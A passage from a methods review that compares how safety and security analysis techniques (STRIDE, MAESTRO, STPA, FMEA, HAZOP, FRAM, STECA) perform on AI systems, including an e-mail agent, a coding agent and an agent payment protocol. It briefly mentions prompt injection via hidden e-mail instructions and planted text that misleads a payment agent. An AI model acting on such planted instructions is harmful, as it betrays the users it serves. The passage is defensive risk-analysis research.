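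Huang's claim that STRIDE doesn't cover an agent that acts unpredictably or pursues the wrong goal without an attacker is better supported. But the six generic methods in the review, STRIDE, PASTA, LINDDUN, OCTAVE, Trike and VAST, all deal with security, privacy or organisational risk. The review omits HAZOP and STPA, which both cover harm without an attacker. The STPA analysis identified the lamp's second refund without any prompts about AI, and Carlucci and colleagues have already applied STPA to a coding agent. Huang's review therefore supports a narrower claim, that generic security methods need to be supplemented when applied to agents.

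## How findings are matched, counted and ranked

To find out whether a generic method needs supplementing, researchers need two lists of findings about the same system, one from the generic method and one from a machine-learning-specific method. Comparing the lengths of the lists can mislead, since one may be longer only because its method splits each problem into more entries.

### One weakness in several rows

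Suppose the e-mail agent refunds the same lamp twice. A HAZOP team might record one row about an extra refund request. STPA analysts might record an unsafe control action and three scenarios: the refund service doesn't confirm the first payment, the case notes omit it, or a dishonest customer asks again. STPA then has four entries and HAZOP has one, but both teams have found the same problem and could fix it with the same check. STRIDE can also inflate a count. Moia and colleagues placed one e-mail with a hidden instruction in four categories, and an analyst who gave each category its own row would count four threats.

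Somebody therefore has to decide which findings match. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes how safety auditors matched the hazards listed by two contractors competing to supply equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Some hazards matched almost word for word, but others required judgement, such as the pair "exposure to excessive noise" and "high audible noise level". The first concerns the operator's hearing, but the second could also cover noise that reveals a position to the enemy. One contractor's "human error" corresponded to three of the other's hazards, including inadequate training. The remaining hazards had no match.

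When one entry matches several on another list, the number of shared findings depends on which list is counted. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods at a service for patients taking blood thinners. One list had a single entry for patients who don't know they have been invited to a clinic, while the other had separate entries for hospital and community invitations. The researchers counted this as one shared risk on the first list and two on the second. Two of them first matched the lists independently, and their agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.48, where 1 is perfect. They then added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion.

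Written rules make matching easier to check. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used MAESTRO to list 48 threats to a Google protocol for payments by AI agents, then compared them with 124 rows from a STRIDE-based tool. For a full match, the rows had to cover the affected part, what goes wrong, the effect on security and any relevant deployment conditions. A partial match could miss details specific to the protocol. Several rows could jointly match one threat, and one row could match several threats, so splitting a threat into more rows did not improve the tool's result.

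A language model proposed the matches, and Aviv and colleagues checked every full or partial one. Two outside annotators then judged whether the unmatched threats were valid and distinct from the matched ones. But nobody rechecked the unmatched threats against the 124 rows, so any match the model missed would make the STRIDE tool look worse.

### Precision, overlap and coverage

Suppose method A reports 50 findings about the e-mail agent and method B reports 60. Independent judges reject 10 of A's and 30 of B's because they are duplicates or could not happen. That leaves 40 valid findings from A and 30 from B, so the longer list had less in it. The judges decide that 12 findings appear on both lists. The number of distinct findings is then 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, and the overlap is

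$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{shared findings}}{\text{all distinct findings}} = \frac{12}{58} \approx 21\%$$

The other measures describe one method at a time. For the table, we assume that a consultant has also supplied a reference list of 25 known attacks.

| Measure | Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Valid findings ÷ reported findings | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
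| Unique findings | Valid findings − shared findings | 40 − 12 = 28 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Coverage | Reference items matched ÷ all reference items | 10 ÷ 25 = 40% | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |

All these numbers depend on the matching rule. If the judges also accepted six partial matches, the overlap would rise from 21% to 35% (18 of 52), and each method would lose six unique findings.

Coverage also depends on who wrote the reference list. Method B does better on the consultant's list of attacks, but if the company instead used 20 past customer complaints about wrong refunds, Method A might match 12 and Method B only 5. Neither list is wrong, but a comparison that used only one of them would favour one method. The problem is worse when the list comes from one of the methods being compared. Aviv and colleagues used their own MAESTRO catalogue as the reference list, so MAESTRO had full coverage by definition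 and the STRIDE tool could at best equal it, though they also checked whether the tool had found anything missing from the catalogue.

Another option is to pool everything the methods found. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) divides each technique's findings by the total from all the techniques and calls the result "recall". It uses "coverage" for the share of different types of safety requirement that a technique addressed, so readers need to check how each paper defines these terms. In the invented case, A found 40 of the 58 pooled findings (69%) and B found 30 (52%). These percentages overstate the performance of both methods because the pool leaves out everything that both missed.

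Accident reports provide a reference list of hazards that doesn't come from any analysis method. Suokas, as summarised by Caseley and colleagues, measured validity as the share of hazards in accident reports that an analysis had identified, and obtained 71% for HAZOP. This measure isn't much use for a new product, which has no accident reports. It may also miss hazards in an old system that never caused an accident.

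A unique finding may already be familiar to the team. A finding may also be new to the team but well known elsewhere. For example, prompt injection could surprise a team that had not read the OWASP list, which includes it. Only a literature search can show that a finding is new to the field, and few of the findings a company needs will be new in that sense. For a company choosing a method, newness to the team probably matters most.

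### Estimating what both methods missed

The overlap between two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many findings are on neither. Biologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They tag the animals they catch, release them, and count how many in the next catch have tags. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord.

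In the invented case, A found 12 of B's 30 findings, or 40%. If B's list is a fair sample of everything there is to find, A found about 40% of the total. A found 40, so the total is about 100. In general,

$$N \approx \frac{N_A \times N_B}{N_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of valid findings and $N_{AB}$ is the number they share. The two methods found 58 between them, so they missed about 42.

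The formula doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Webster and Kemp derive a formula for the average number missed, treating every possible total as equally likely before the number of shared items is known:

$$\frac{(N_A - N_{AB} + 1)(N_B - N_{AB} + 1)}{N_{AB} - 2} = \frac{29 \times 19}{10} \approx 55$$

Their formula for the spread gives the estimated total of about 113 a standard deviation of about 26. That is too imprecise for a company to use in deciding when to stop looking. The estimate is even less reliable when the lists share fewer findings, and the simple formula gives an infinite total when they share none.

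Capture-recapture assumes that the methods are independent, so one is no more likely to find something because another found it, and that all findings are equally easy to find. Hazard analyses often violate these assumptions. Caseley and colleagues illustrate the second problem with one analysis that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20 of the same 30, for which the formula gives a total of 30. The first analysis may have found every hazard, or the second may have been cursory and found only the easy ones.

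The estimate is too low when both teams are unable to see the same weaknesses. Suppose the e-mail agent really has 150 weaknesses, 50 of which involve servers and software libraries missing from the diagram both teams used. Among the other 100, A finds 40 and B finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 100, and would be 100 even if 500 weaknesses involved parts missing from the diagram. The same bias can affect estimates of migrant deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) warns that if media reports repeat other sources, its model will overestimate how complete the records are and underestimate the deaths.

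The formula is also likely to overestimate the total when researchers compare a safety method with a security method. HAZOP teams mostly look for accidents and STRIDE teams for attacks, so their lists may share very little even if each team has found nearly everything in its own area. The estimate would then be far too high. Strict matching also raises the estimate, because each missed match lowers the shared count. In the invented case, accepting the six partial matches would reduce the estimate from 100 to 67.

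In the Ministry of Defence project, the estimated total number of hazards fell from about 68 midway through the assessment to 47 at the end. The two contractors' midway lists had 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common, excluding some optional features that the customer later abandoned. Their final lists had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, making 46 distinct hazards, one fewer than the estimate. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have come from hazard identification maturing.

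However, the two lists already contained 56 distinct hazards at the midpoint, more than the final estimate of the total. The contractors must have dropped or merged some entries, or the second auditor, who worked without seeing the first auditor's results, must have accepted more matches. The contractors also followed the same safety standard and both used HAZOP with checklists, so they probably tended to miss some of the same hazards. The final estimate is best treated as a minimum.

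### Severity scores on different scales

The methods measure severity in different ways, and some don't score it at all.

FMEA analysts often calculate a risk priority number. They rate how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect, usually from 1 to 10, then multiply the ratings:

$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

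The e-mail agent might send one customer's records to another. This is severe but rare, so the analysts rate it 9 × 2 × 5 = 90. The agent might also send a reply a day late, which is mild but fairly common, so they rate it 3 × 6 × 5 = 90. The company would probably want to deal with the leaked records first, but the two scores are equal. The ratings are also only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, so it isn't clear what the product measures. Analysts can avoid some of this confusion by reporting the three ratings separately.

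Even variants of FMEA use different scales. In the version that Potts and colleagues tested, participants rated likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, but not detection, and a grid turned each pair of ratings into a colour from green to red.

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for weaknesses in AI agents, starts from a CVSS score. CVSS is the standard 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. Assessors then rate ten features of the agent, such as autonomy and use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 and add them up. In the original 2025 version, OWASP averaged the two scores and scaled the result:

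$$\text{AIVSS} = \frac{\text{CVSS} + F}{2} \times T$$

Here $F$ is the total for the ten features. $T$ is a threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness and 0.97 if there is only a working demonstration. Aviv and colleagues used this version, with an extra factor for existing defences that they set to 1. One of their threats is that somebody plants misleading text in the material an agent reads before the user authorises a payment. It has a CVSS score of 8.3 and a feature total of 6.5, so

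$$\frac{8.3 + 6.5}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 7.2$$

which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

The average can lower a score as well as raise it. Another of their threats, the reuse of an old payment authorisation, has a CVSS score of 8.9 (High) but an AIVSS score of 6.3 (Medium) when a single agent is involved, because the agent has few of the listed features, giving a feature total of 4.

OWASP has since replaced the average. In version 0.8, whose release Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, the features can only add to the CVSS score:

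$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(\text{CVSS} + (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right) \times M$$

$M$ is 1 if defences are weak or absent and falls to 0.67 if they are strong. With the same inputs, the planted text would now score 9.4, which is Critical, and the reused authorisation 9.3, although a new assessment might give a different $F$ because the list of features has changed slightly. OWASP's example of a failure that spreads between agents rose from 7.1 to 9.4. Its CVSS score stayed at 7.1 and its feature total rose only from 7.5 to 8, so nearly all of the increase came from the new formula. AIVSS scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different versions.

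STPA does not assign likelihoods to its findings, so a company can rank them by the severity of the losses linked to them but not by likelihood.

Severities from different methods can't be compared directly. No formula converts a risk priority number of 90 into an AIVSS score, and STPA has no equivalent of either. A method that labels more of its findings High doesn't necessarily find more serious problems, because the difference may come from its scale. Even within AIVSS, OWASP advises against averaging scores across findings and says to treat scores in the same band as equivalent.

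A comparison can still use severity if the same people re-rate every finding on one scale. They could rate the loss alone, which all the methods describe at least indirectly. To include likelihood, they would have to estimate it for the STPA findings too. Their ratings will still vary. The two defence contractors gave the same severity to only 23 of their 35 shared hazards, and two hazards were three levels apart, negligible on one list and catastrophic on the other. Some differences were reasonable because the designs differed in ways such as how toxic their materials were. Raters may agree more when they use one set of instructions on one design. The eight people who re-scored threats for Aviv and colleagues worked this way and mostly agreed.

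### Other reasons two lists differ

Two hazard lists can differ because different people wrote them. In one of the studies by Suokas that Caseley and colleagues describe, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Potts and colleagues cite an experiment in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process. The teams mapped the process similarly but identified few of the same risks, so a comparison with one team per method can't show which differences come from the methods.

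When the same people do both analyses, the second has an advantage because they learned about the system during the first. Potts and colleagues used different participants for each method, but the same facilitators ran both workshops on one day. They acknowledge that anything the facilitators carried over from the first workshop would make the methods look more alike than they are. One workshop lasted two hours and the other six, including lunch, so participants in the longer one might have found more risks whichever method they used.

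Differences between diagrams are harder to handle. Potts and colleagues gave both groups the same breakdown of the clinic's work, so neither method gained from a more detailed breakdown. This is sensible when the methods differ only in their prompts. But MAESTRO's seven layers are part of the method, so replacing them with a data-flow diagram would mean no longer testing MAESTRO. It is fairer to give each team the same documents and let it draw its own diagram, as long as drawing time counts towards the total.

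Giving methods the same material can also make their results more similar. Aviv and colleagues gave the STRIDE tool the description of the payment process that they had used for their own catalogue, and they note that this may have increased the agreement. They also ran the tool only once on each version of the system, so they couldn't measure how much its output varies between runs.

Finally, researchers often judge methods they designed themselves, as Qi and colleagues did with DeepSTPA. They know what their method is supposed to find, are likely to apply it more skillfully than the alternative, and may be quicker to accept its findings as valid. These biases can arise without dishonesty. Using independent judges addresses only the bias in accepting findings.

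### A fairer trial

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner dealt with some of these problems by rotating three groups of students through three techniques and three systems. Each group used every technique once and never analysed the same system twice, and the students didn't know the hypotheses. But only one group tried each combination of technique and system, so an unusually good group could still have affected the result.

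A trial of STRIDE and MAESTRO on the e-mail agent could randomly assign 12 teams with similar experience, six to each method. Every team would get the same training time, documents and number of hours. The researchers would write the matching rules before seeing any findings. Someone would then rewrite each finding in a common form that gives the part affected, the situation, what goes wrong and the loss, because a phrase such as "layer 5" would reveal the method to the judges. Two judges would independently decide which findings were valid and which matched, and rate the severity of each loss. The researchers would report how often the judges agreed before the judges discussed their answers.

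With several teams per method, the researchers could compare the overlap between methods with the overlap within each one. Suppose two STRIDE teams typically share 25% of their findings, while a STRIDE team and a MAESTRO team share 21%. Most of the difference between any two lists would then come from the teams, and the company might gain almost as much from a second STRIDE team as from a new method. If two STRIDE teams typically shared 60%, a 21% overlap between methods would be good evidence that teams find different things with MAESTRO.

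Six more teams could use STRIDE's prompts with MAESTRO's layers as the system model. If they found most of what the MAESTRO teams found, the layers would probably matter more than the threat lists.

The main obstacle is the number of people needed. The student teams that Scandariato and colleagues studied averaged about 25 person-hours per STRIDE analysis. At that rate, 18 teams would need about 450 person-hours before anyone began matching their findings.

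## Safety methods compared on the same system

Researchers have compared safety methods on a much smaller scale than the trial proposed above. Most of their studies had one analyst or one small team per method, and most of the systems contained little or no machine learning. All the methods except DeepSTPA were generic. The results still help in judging ML-specific methods because they show how much a company can gain by adding a second generic method. An ML-specific method that adds no more than that may not be worth learning.

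### FMEA and STPA on a text-to-image product

In the most relevant study, *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image product to find out whether the methods would reveal social and ethical risks. They analysed the product at three points: when engineers process the training data, when engineers combine the image model with other models, and when an artist uses the result.

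The researchers first had to learn how text-to-image tools work, so they held workshops with 15 artists from six countries and hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed such tools. They also used published documents, including one that lists the data filters for Google's Parti model.

An analyst using FMEA lists the steps of a process or the functions of a component, then considers how each could go wrong, what the effect would be, why it might happen and how somebody would notice. Rismani and colleagues used a few standard types of failure, such as complete loss, partial loss and excess, which work much like HAZOP's guidewords.

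| Point | Examined with FMEA | Failure modes | Examined with STPA | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Six filtering steps | 22 | Four commands about filters and data requirements | 22 |
| Integration | Prompt filter, image model, image filter | 14 | Six commands from two teams to the three models | 16 |
| Use by an artist | Three steps in a film-maker's work | 11 | Three commands linking client, film-maker, tool and viewer | 9 |
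| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

The equal totals probably have more to do with the analyst than with the methods. One author led all six analyses, spent 10 to 12 hours on each and did not aim for complete lists. Someone who gives two methods equal time and stops before exhausting either will probably produce two lists of similar length.

The lists differ more in content. At the data-processing point, all 22 failure modes were faults in filters. In six the filter removes too little, in six it removes too much, in six it doesn't work at all, and in four it has unintended effects. Rismani and colleagues judged that 12 had clear social or ethical implications. The other 10 mainly affected image quality or how well the images matched the prompts.

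One failure mode is that a filter meant to remove non-English text also removes new English words, or words used mainly by certain social groups. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the finished product might work poorly for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem widely discussed.

The lead author used STPA and found the same problem, along with others that arise between teams. For example, the team that decides what the data may contain could send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. An FMEA of the filtering steps has no obvious place for this delay unless the analyst lists "agree the requirements" as a step, so the difference in findings comes partly from where the analysis began.

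The pattern was similar at the integration point. One failure mode was a prompt filter that misses Arabic written in Latin letters, and another was a filter that reflects one group's norms and works poorly for others. STPA again drew attention to the people around the models. The product team did not see the image filter's results, so it might set the wrong limits on what the image model could generate.

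At the last point, the lead author used FMEA to identify problems such as an artist being unable to write prompts in their own language. With STPA, the lead author also considered the artist's client, whose requirements might be vague, late or too restrictive. Some of these entries are weak. For example, one is that the film-maker's prompts don't produce very interesting images, which could be found without a hazard analysis.

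Rismani and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 failure modes match the 47 unsafe control actions, and readers can't work it out from the paper. It prints only samples of the failure modes, and its appendix gives the same eight unsafe control actions as the full list for both data processing and integration, although the text counts 22 and 16 respectively. The paper puts the total for both methods at more than 50, although the two counts add up to 94, and doesn't explain whether duplicates account for the difference.

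The study also cannot show which method found more serious problems, because only FMEA produced scores. The published examples score between 80 and 315 out of a possible 1,000. The highest score is for a filter that lets some sensitive data through. Having no such filter scored only 80, even though the lead author gave it the maximum severity, because it seemed less likely and easier to detect. A prompt filter that rejects harmless requests scored 245, about three times as much. A company that worked through these problems in order of score would fix the prompt filter before adding the missing data filter.

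Rismani and colleagues judged whether a finding was new by considering whether anyone had reported it in the literature or the media. They give examples but no count. They also note that companies usually keep internal problems confidential. Some STPA findings, such as a team running late, may therefore seem new only because companies don't disclose these problems.

One person used both methods in the study, which probably made the lists more alike. Three co-authors gave feedback, but nobody on the team had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The STPA for data processing left out two of the six commands in its diagram, and the FMEA of the film-maker's work covered only three of its seven steps.

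The product, which has one filter before the image model and another after it, resembles the public demonstrations of 2022, when DALL-E 2 and Parti were new. A current product might need a different list of components, and some of the failure modes may be out of date. The findings about late requirements and missing feedback probably still apply, since they depend on how companies organise their work.

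Rismani and colleagues concluded that FMEA was especially thorough on processes and that STPA was good at exposing problems between parts of a system. They suggest that the people who run a process could do the FMEA, while people with a broader view do the STPA. They would start STPA earlier, because changing how parts interact is often harder than changing a single step. But PHASE, the adaptation they published the following year, builds on STPA alone. They justify this partly by the standard argument against methods that break a system into parts. The earlier study partly supports that argument but gives no reason to drop FMEA.

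### Brakes and container carriers

Other comparisons have covered more methods but less machine learning. Sun, Li and Zio (2021) considered four methods for automatic emergency braking in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*. Analysts use FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, to examine how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to cause an accident, even when no single activity has failed.

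Sun and colleagues analysed the basic braking system, without a neural network, that later served as the baseline for DeepSTPA. They evaluated the methods with a technology acceptance model, which researchers normally use to predict whether people will adopt a new tool. This helps a company choose a method its engineers will keep using, but is less useful for choosing the method that finds the most hazards, because an easy method can still miss many hazards. They also discuss combining the methods, which would make sense if each had different strengths.

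In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023), Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues compared HAZOP and STPA on driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. The vehicles share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and pedestrians. One program controls the port's overall logistics, another sends each vehicle the next part of its route, and a third controls access to the area. The published description of the system doesn't mention any learned component.

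Two researchers carried out the HAZOP and three others carried out the STPA. The teams exchanged some ideas at the start to agree on a definition of the system and a similar level of detail, then worked separately for a similar amount of time. Using separate teams avoids the main weakness of the text-to-image study, where one person led both analyses. However, Heikkilä and colleagues chose not to base their evaluation on numbers and published no counts, so the results depend on the participants' impressions.

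The teams found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the hazards came from commands that arrive late or in the wrong order, and both methods have prompts for those. Heikkilä and colleagues noted that a HAZOP team can add its own guidewords, which might help it find hazards specific to autonomous machines, but they didn't identify any such guidewords in this case. This is slight evidence that the standard guidewords are enough for an automated system, though a system with a learned component might have given them more reason to add some.

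They did find that the methods encourage people to consider different things. STPA leads analysts to consider the situations in which a command is unsafe, and how a system that works as designed can still cause harm. It also leads them to check whether feedback shows that a command took effect, which HAZOP can overlook. This gap allowed the e-mail agent to refund the lamp twice.

STPA had disadvantages too. Participants needed to understand the method and control engineering much better than they did for HAZOP. A newcomer can follow a HAZOP with a good leader because most people understand the idea of a deviation, but STPA terms such as "loss scenario" take longer to learn. The STPA results also contained so much text that they sometimes hindered group work, although their fixed wording made them easier for outsiders to check.

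Heikkilä and colleagues conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might replace it, but that this needs more research. The similar scenarios suggest that a company already using HAZOP on such a machine would gain a modest number of findings from STPA, but we can't estimate how many without counts.

### Whether STPA finds everything that other methods find

In *An STPA Primer* (2013), Leveson writes that the causes identified with STPA are a "superset" of those identified with other techniques. If that were true, a company using STPA would not need HAZOP or FMEA, except perhaps to rank its findings.

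Leveson argues on theoretical grounds that STAMP covers both component failures and bad interactions between working parts, so a method based on it, such as STPA, should find both. STPA can therefore include any cause on an FMEA list, but an analyst with limited time may not record every one.

Leveson also gives evidence from real projects. The table separates projects where STPA produced new findings from those where it also reproduced everything on the older list, as it must for its findings to be a superset of that list.

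| System | Result reported in the primer | Did STPA reproduce the whole older list? |
|---|---|---|
| US missile defence | Two people found enough problems in three months to delay deployment by six months | Not stated |
| HTV, a Japanese cargo spacecraft | STPA covered everything in the fault tree analysis and added problems in design and software | Yes |
| A procedure for aircraft to change altitude | STPA covered every cause in the official analysis and added many more | Yes |
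| A nuclear power plant | Only STPA revealed the scenario behind a real accident, which the analysts did not know about | Not stated |
| A blood gas analyser | FMEA produced 75 scenarios and STPA 175, nine of them leading to the behaviour behind a product recall | Not stated |

The nuclear study has the best design in some respects, because experts in each technique applied it themselves and the accident provided a test independent of the methods. But a single accident can't show that STPA covers everything. The blood gas comparison is impressive for the difference in effort as well, since one person worked for two weeks and a team worked for a year. Even so, the 175 scenarios could leave out some of the original 75.

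A later comparison on the warning system of the UH-60MU helicopter supports the claim more directly. Leveson and a co-author from the US Air Force compared STPA with a separate analysis that used traditional methods. They report that STPA found all the same causes and others. In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas wrote that STPA had found every scenario from the traditional methods in all such comparisons. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for this.

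*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) still says STPA is often considered to find a superset of the causes that classical techniques identify. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* supports a weaker claim. It concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis, but a better method can still miss something that a worse one would catch.

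In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues noted that people who had developed STPA, or helped to, had run the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. Sulaman's group compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. An algorithm estimates the chance of a collision using information from a camera, radar and motion sensors. The researchers don't describe any part of the system as using machine learning.

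Sulaman had already analysed the system in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014), so Beer did the FMEA using the same documents, without seeing the earlier results. They did not time the work precisely but estimated that both analyses took about the same time. Beer found 21 hazards with FMEA, and Sulaman found 22 with STPA.

The number of shared hazards is less clear. Sulaman and colleagues write that 13 were found with both methods, 9 only with STPA and 8 only with FMEA, but their detailed matching gives different numbers for the two lists.

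| | STPA list | FMEA list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards with a match on the other list | 11 | 13 |
| Hazards without a match | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 22 | 21 |

The numbers differ because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. The "9" seems to come from subtracting the 13 matched FMEA hazards from the 22 STPA hazards. The paper's percentages support 11, because it classes 18% of the hazards found only with STPA as component interaction errors, which fits 2 out of 11 but no whole number out of 9.

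If each of those pairs counts as one hazard, the overlap is 11 out of 30, or 37%. FMEA then has 19 hazards, and the capture-recapture formula gives a total of

$$\frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38$$

which suggests that the two analysts missed about eight between them. That is probably too low, because they used the same description of the system and neither found a hazard caused by human error.

The matching was also fairly strict. Three of the hazards found only with STPA involve the car braking automatically when it doesn't need to, for slightly different reasons. Two others involve the engine failing to reduce its torque, although a third STPA hazard with the same outcome matched an item on the FMEA list. Grouping hazards by outcome would leave fewer that were unique to STPA.

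Even so, the eight hazards found only with FMEA are hard to reconcile with the superset claim. One of them, the brakes failing to switch from automatic to manual control, had a risk score of 80 out of 125, which no other failure mode exceeded. Another was an attacker posing as a sensor, but it scored low because Beer considered it very unlikely.

The first of two reasonable defences of the claim is that Sulaman may have missed these hazards through inexperience, not because of a flaw in STPA. Sulaman had five years of research experience, while Beer had 20 years in industry. A more experienced STPA analyst might well have considered what happens when the driver tries to take over the brakes. But if every omission is the analyst's fault, the claim is only that an ideal analyst could find every hazard with STPA, and a company needs to know what its own staff are likely to find.

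The second defence is that Leveson's claim is about causes, while Sulaman and colleagues counted hazards. For the hazards on both lists, the causes Sulaman listed using STPA were better: they were more detailed and more often included late or missing signals. Some of the causes on the FMEA list were as vague as "software failure". But each hazard found only with FMEA had causes too. One was a software defect in handling the switch to manual braking, and Sulaman did not record the hazard it causes.

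Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference in the types of hazard that FMEA and STPA identified, except that STPA produced two unique hazards involving interactions between components and FMEA produced none. This fits the theory behind STPA, but two hazards are too few to confirm it. Their conclusion that the methods complement each other is better supported, because either method alone would have missed roughly a quarter to a third of the 30 hazards.

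In the text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues wrote that STPA revealed "some" of the same new problems as FMEA during data processing, which implies that it didn't reveal all of them. An analyst who already knows FMEA could reasonably keep using it and add STPA for causes and for problems between teams.

### Three methods on an AI coding agent

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied three methods to an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. They were most concerned about losing control of the company's software and infrastructure. Unlike the brakes and the container carriers, this system has a learned model at its centre. Most of the findings concern the people, policies and ordinary software that make up most of the system around the model.

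Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, FRAM and STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method related to STPA for systems that exist only as a description. An analyst using STECA reads the description and checks whether each control has someone in charge of it, whether that person gets feedback, and whether the controllers coordinate. The researchers wrote their own description of a typical AI developer, based on companies' published safety frameworks and on laws already in force.

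The three methods produced different kinds of finding.

| Method | Main question | Output | Typical finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| STECA | Is the published plan complete and consistent? | About 50 gaps or inconsistencies | A responsibility that no named person or team holds |
| STPA | How could a command lead to harm? | Eight hazards, with unsafe control actions and scenarios | A correct decision that takes effect too late |
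| FRAM | Could ordinary work cause harm with nothing broken? | Four patterns | Safeguards that drift out of step with the system over time |

The STECA list is about six times as long as the STPA list, but the lengths don't measure how much each method found, because the methods count different things. A STECA item may be a single missing name in a public document, whereas a FRAM pattern describes how several activities affect one another over months. The eight STPA hazards come from the method's first step, where the handbook recommends a short list, so their number depends more on that advice than on the system.

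Many of the STECA findings also need checking inside a company. For example, if a published framework requires regular risk summaries but doesn't name who writes them, the company may still have assigned someone. Carlucci and colleagues say the gaps they found are in the public record and may not exist in practice. The findings could still help an outside regulator decide what to ask for.

Some findings overlap. The team's STECA analysis found that nobody in the published record was responsible for keeping certain policies up to date. Their FRAM analysis described how such policies might gradually stop fitting the work, which is a possible consequence of that gap. Counting these as two unique findings would exaggerate how much FRAM added, but counting them as one would lose FRAM's explanation of the consequence. Carlucci and colleagues ran the methods in parallel, but they recommend that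 others use STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can draw on the last.

The generic methods needed little adaptation. Carlucci and colleagues used STECA and STPA in their standard forms. For FRAM, they had to drop the usual assumption that people's behaviour varies and technology's doesn't, because an AI agent's behaviour varies too. That is a much smaller change than writing a new list of threats or adding a model's layers to the diagram.

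Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP and FMEA after reviewing the methods, without trying either on the coding agent. They rejected HAZOP because it assumes that every part has a clear design intent, and FMEA because it concentrates on the failures of individual parts. These reasons are sensible, but the collision avoidance study gives some reason for caution, since FMEA found hazards there that STPA had missed. Carlucci and colleagues also say that tests of the model alone would have produced none of their findings. That seems likely, but it doesn't show how an ML-specific method such as MAESTRO would have done.

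Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings, because outsiders don't have the records of how often incidents happen and how bad they are. They thought that estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were, so they left the ranking to developers with access to those records. This is more honest than inventing scores, but readers can't tell from the study whether the most serious problems came from STECA, STPA or FRAM.

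Language models may also have affected the comparison. Carlucci and colleagues had one model generate candidate scenarios for the STPA and another sort them into groups. They also used a model to suggest connections and patterns for the FRAM and to help read the source documents for the STECA. They reviewed its STECA output by hand and discarded two FRAM patterns, one because it was unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They acknowledge that the models could have skewed which scenarios they considered. If a model tends to suggest the same few problems whatever the method, the three lists will look more alike than if people had written them.

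## Security methods compared on the same system

The most detailed comparison of a generic security method with an ML-specific one relied even more on language models. Aviv and colleagues compared the 48 threats they listed using MAESTRO with the output of STRIDE GPT, a tool that uses a language model to list STRIDE threats from a description of a system. Both lists covered version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google released in April 2026 to let AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf.

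### Forty-eight threats to a payment protocol

AP2 relies on signed records called mandates. One mandate shows that the user agreed to a purchase, and another that they agreed to pay for it. Users can approve each purchase themselves, or set limits in advance and let the agent sign within them. The signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but they don't protect what the agent reads before writing it, such as product descriptions and messages from other agents.

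Google leaves much of the surrounding design to whoever builds the system, so Aviv and colleagues analysed five designs. In the simplest, one shopping agent deals with one merchant agent. Each of the other four adds a separate tool server for each side, a team of agents on each side, a marketplace that acts for many sellers, or a single tool server that both sides share.

Aviv and colleagues ran the STRIDE tool once for each design. It produced 124 rows in total, 28 for the marketplace and 24 for each of the other four designs. The five descriptions they gave it differed only in the part about the design, and left out MAESTRO's terms and the titles of the catalogued threats. When they checked the 32 matches that a second language model had proposed, they changed only one, from full to partial.

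They had already sorted their threats into five families, according to what each threat corrupts.

| Family | What the threats corrupt | Full match | Partial match | Missed | Total | Rated High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | The agent's picture of what the user wants | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Authority spoofing | The evidence of who approved or signed | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
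| Supply chain and trust roots | The software, tools and directories that agents rely on | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| State binding | The link between what the user approved and what happens | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Accountability | The records of who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 | 8 |

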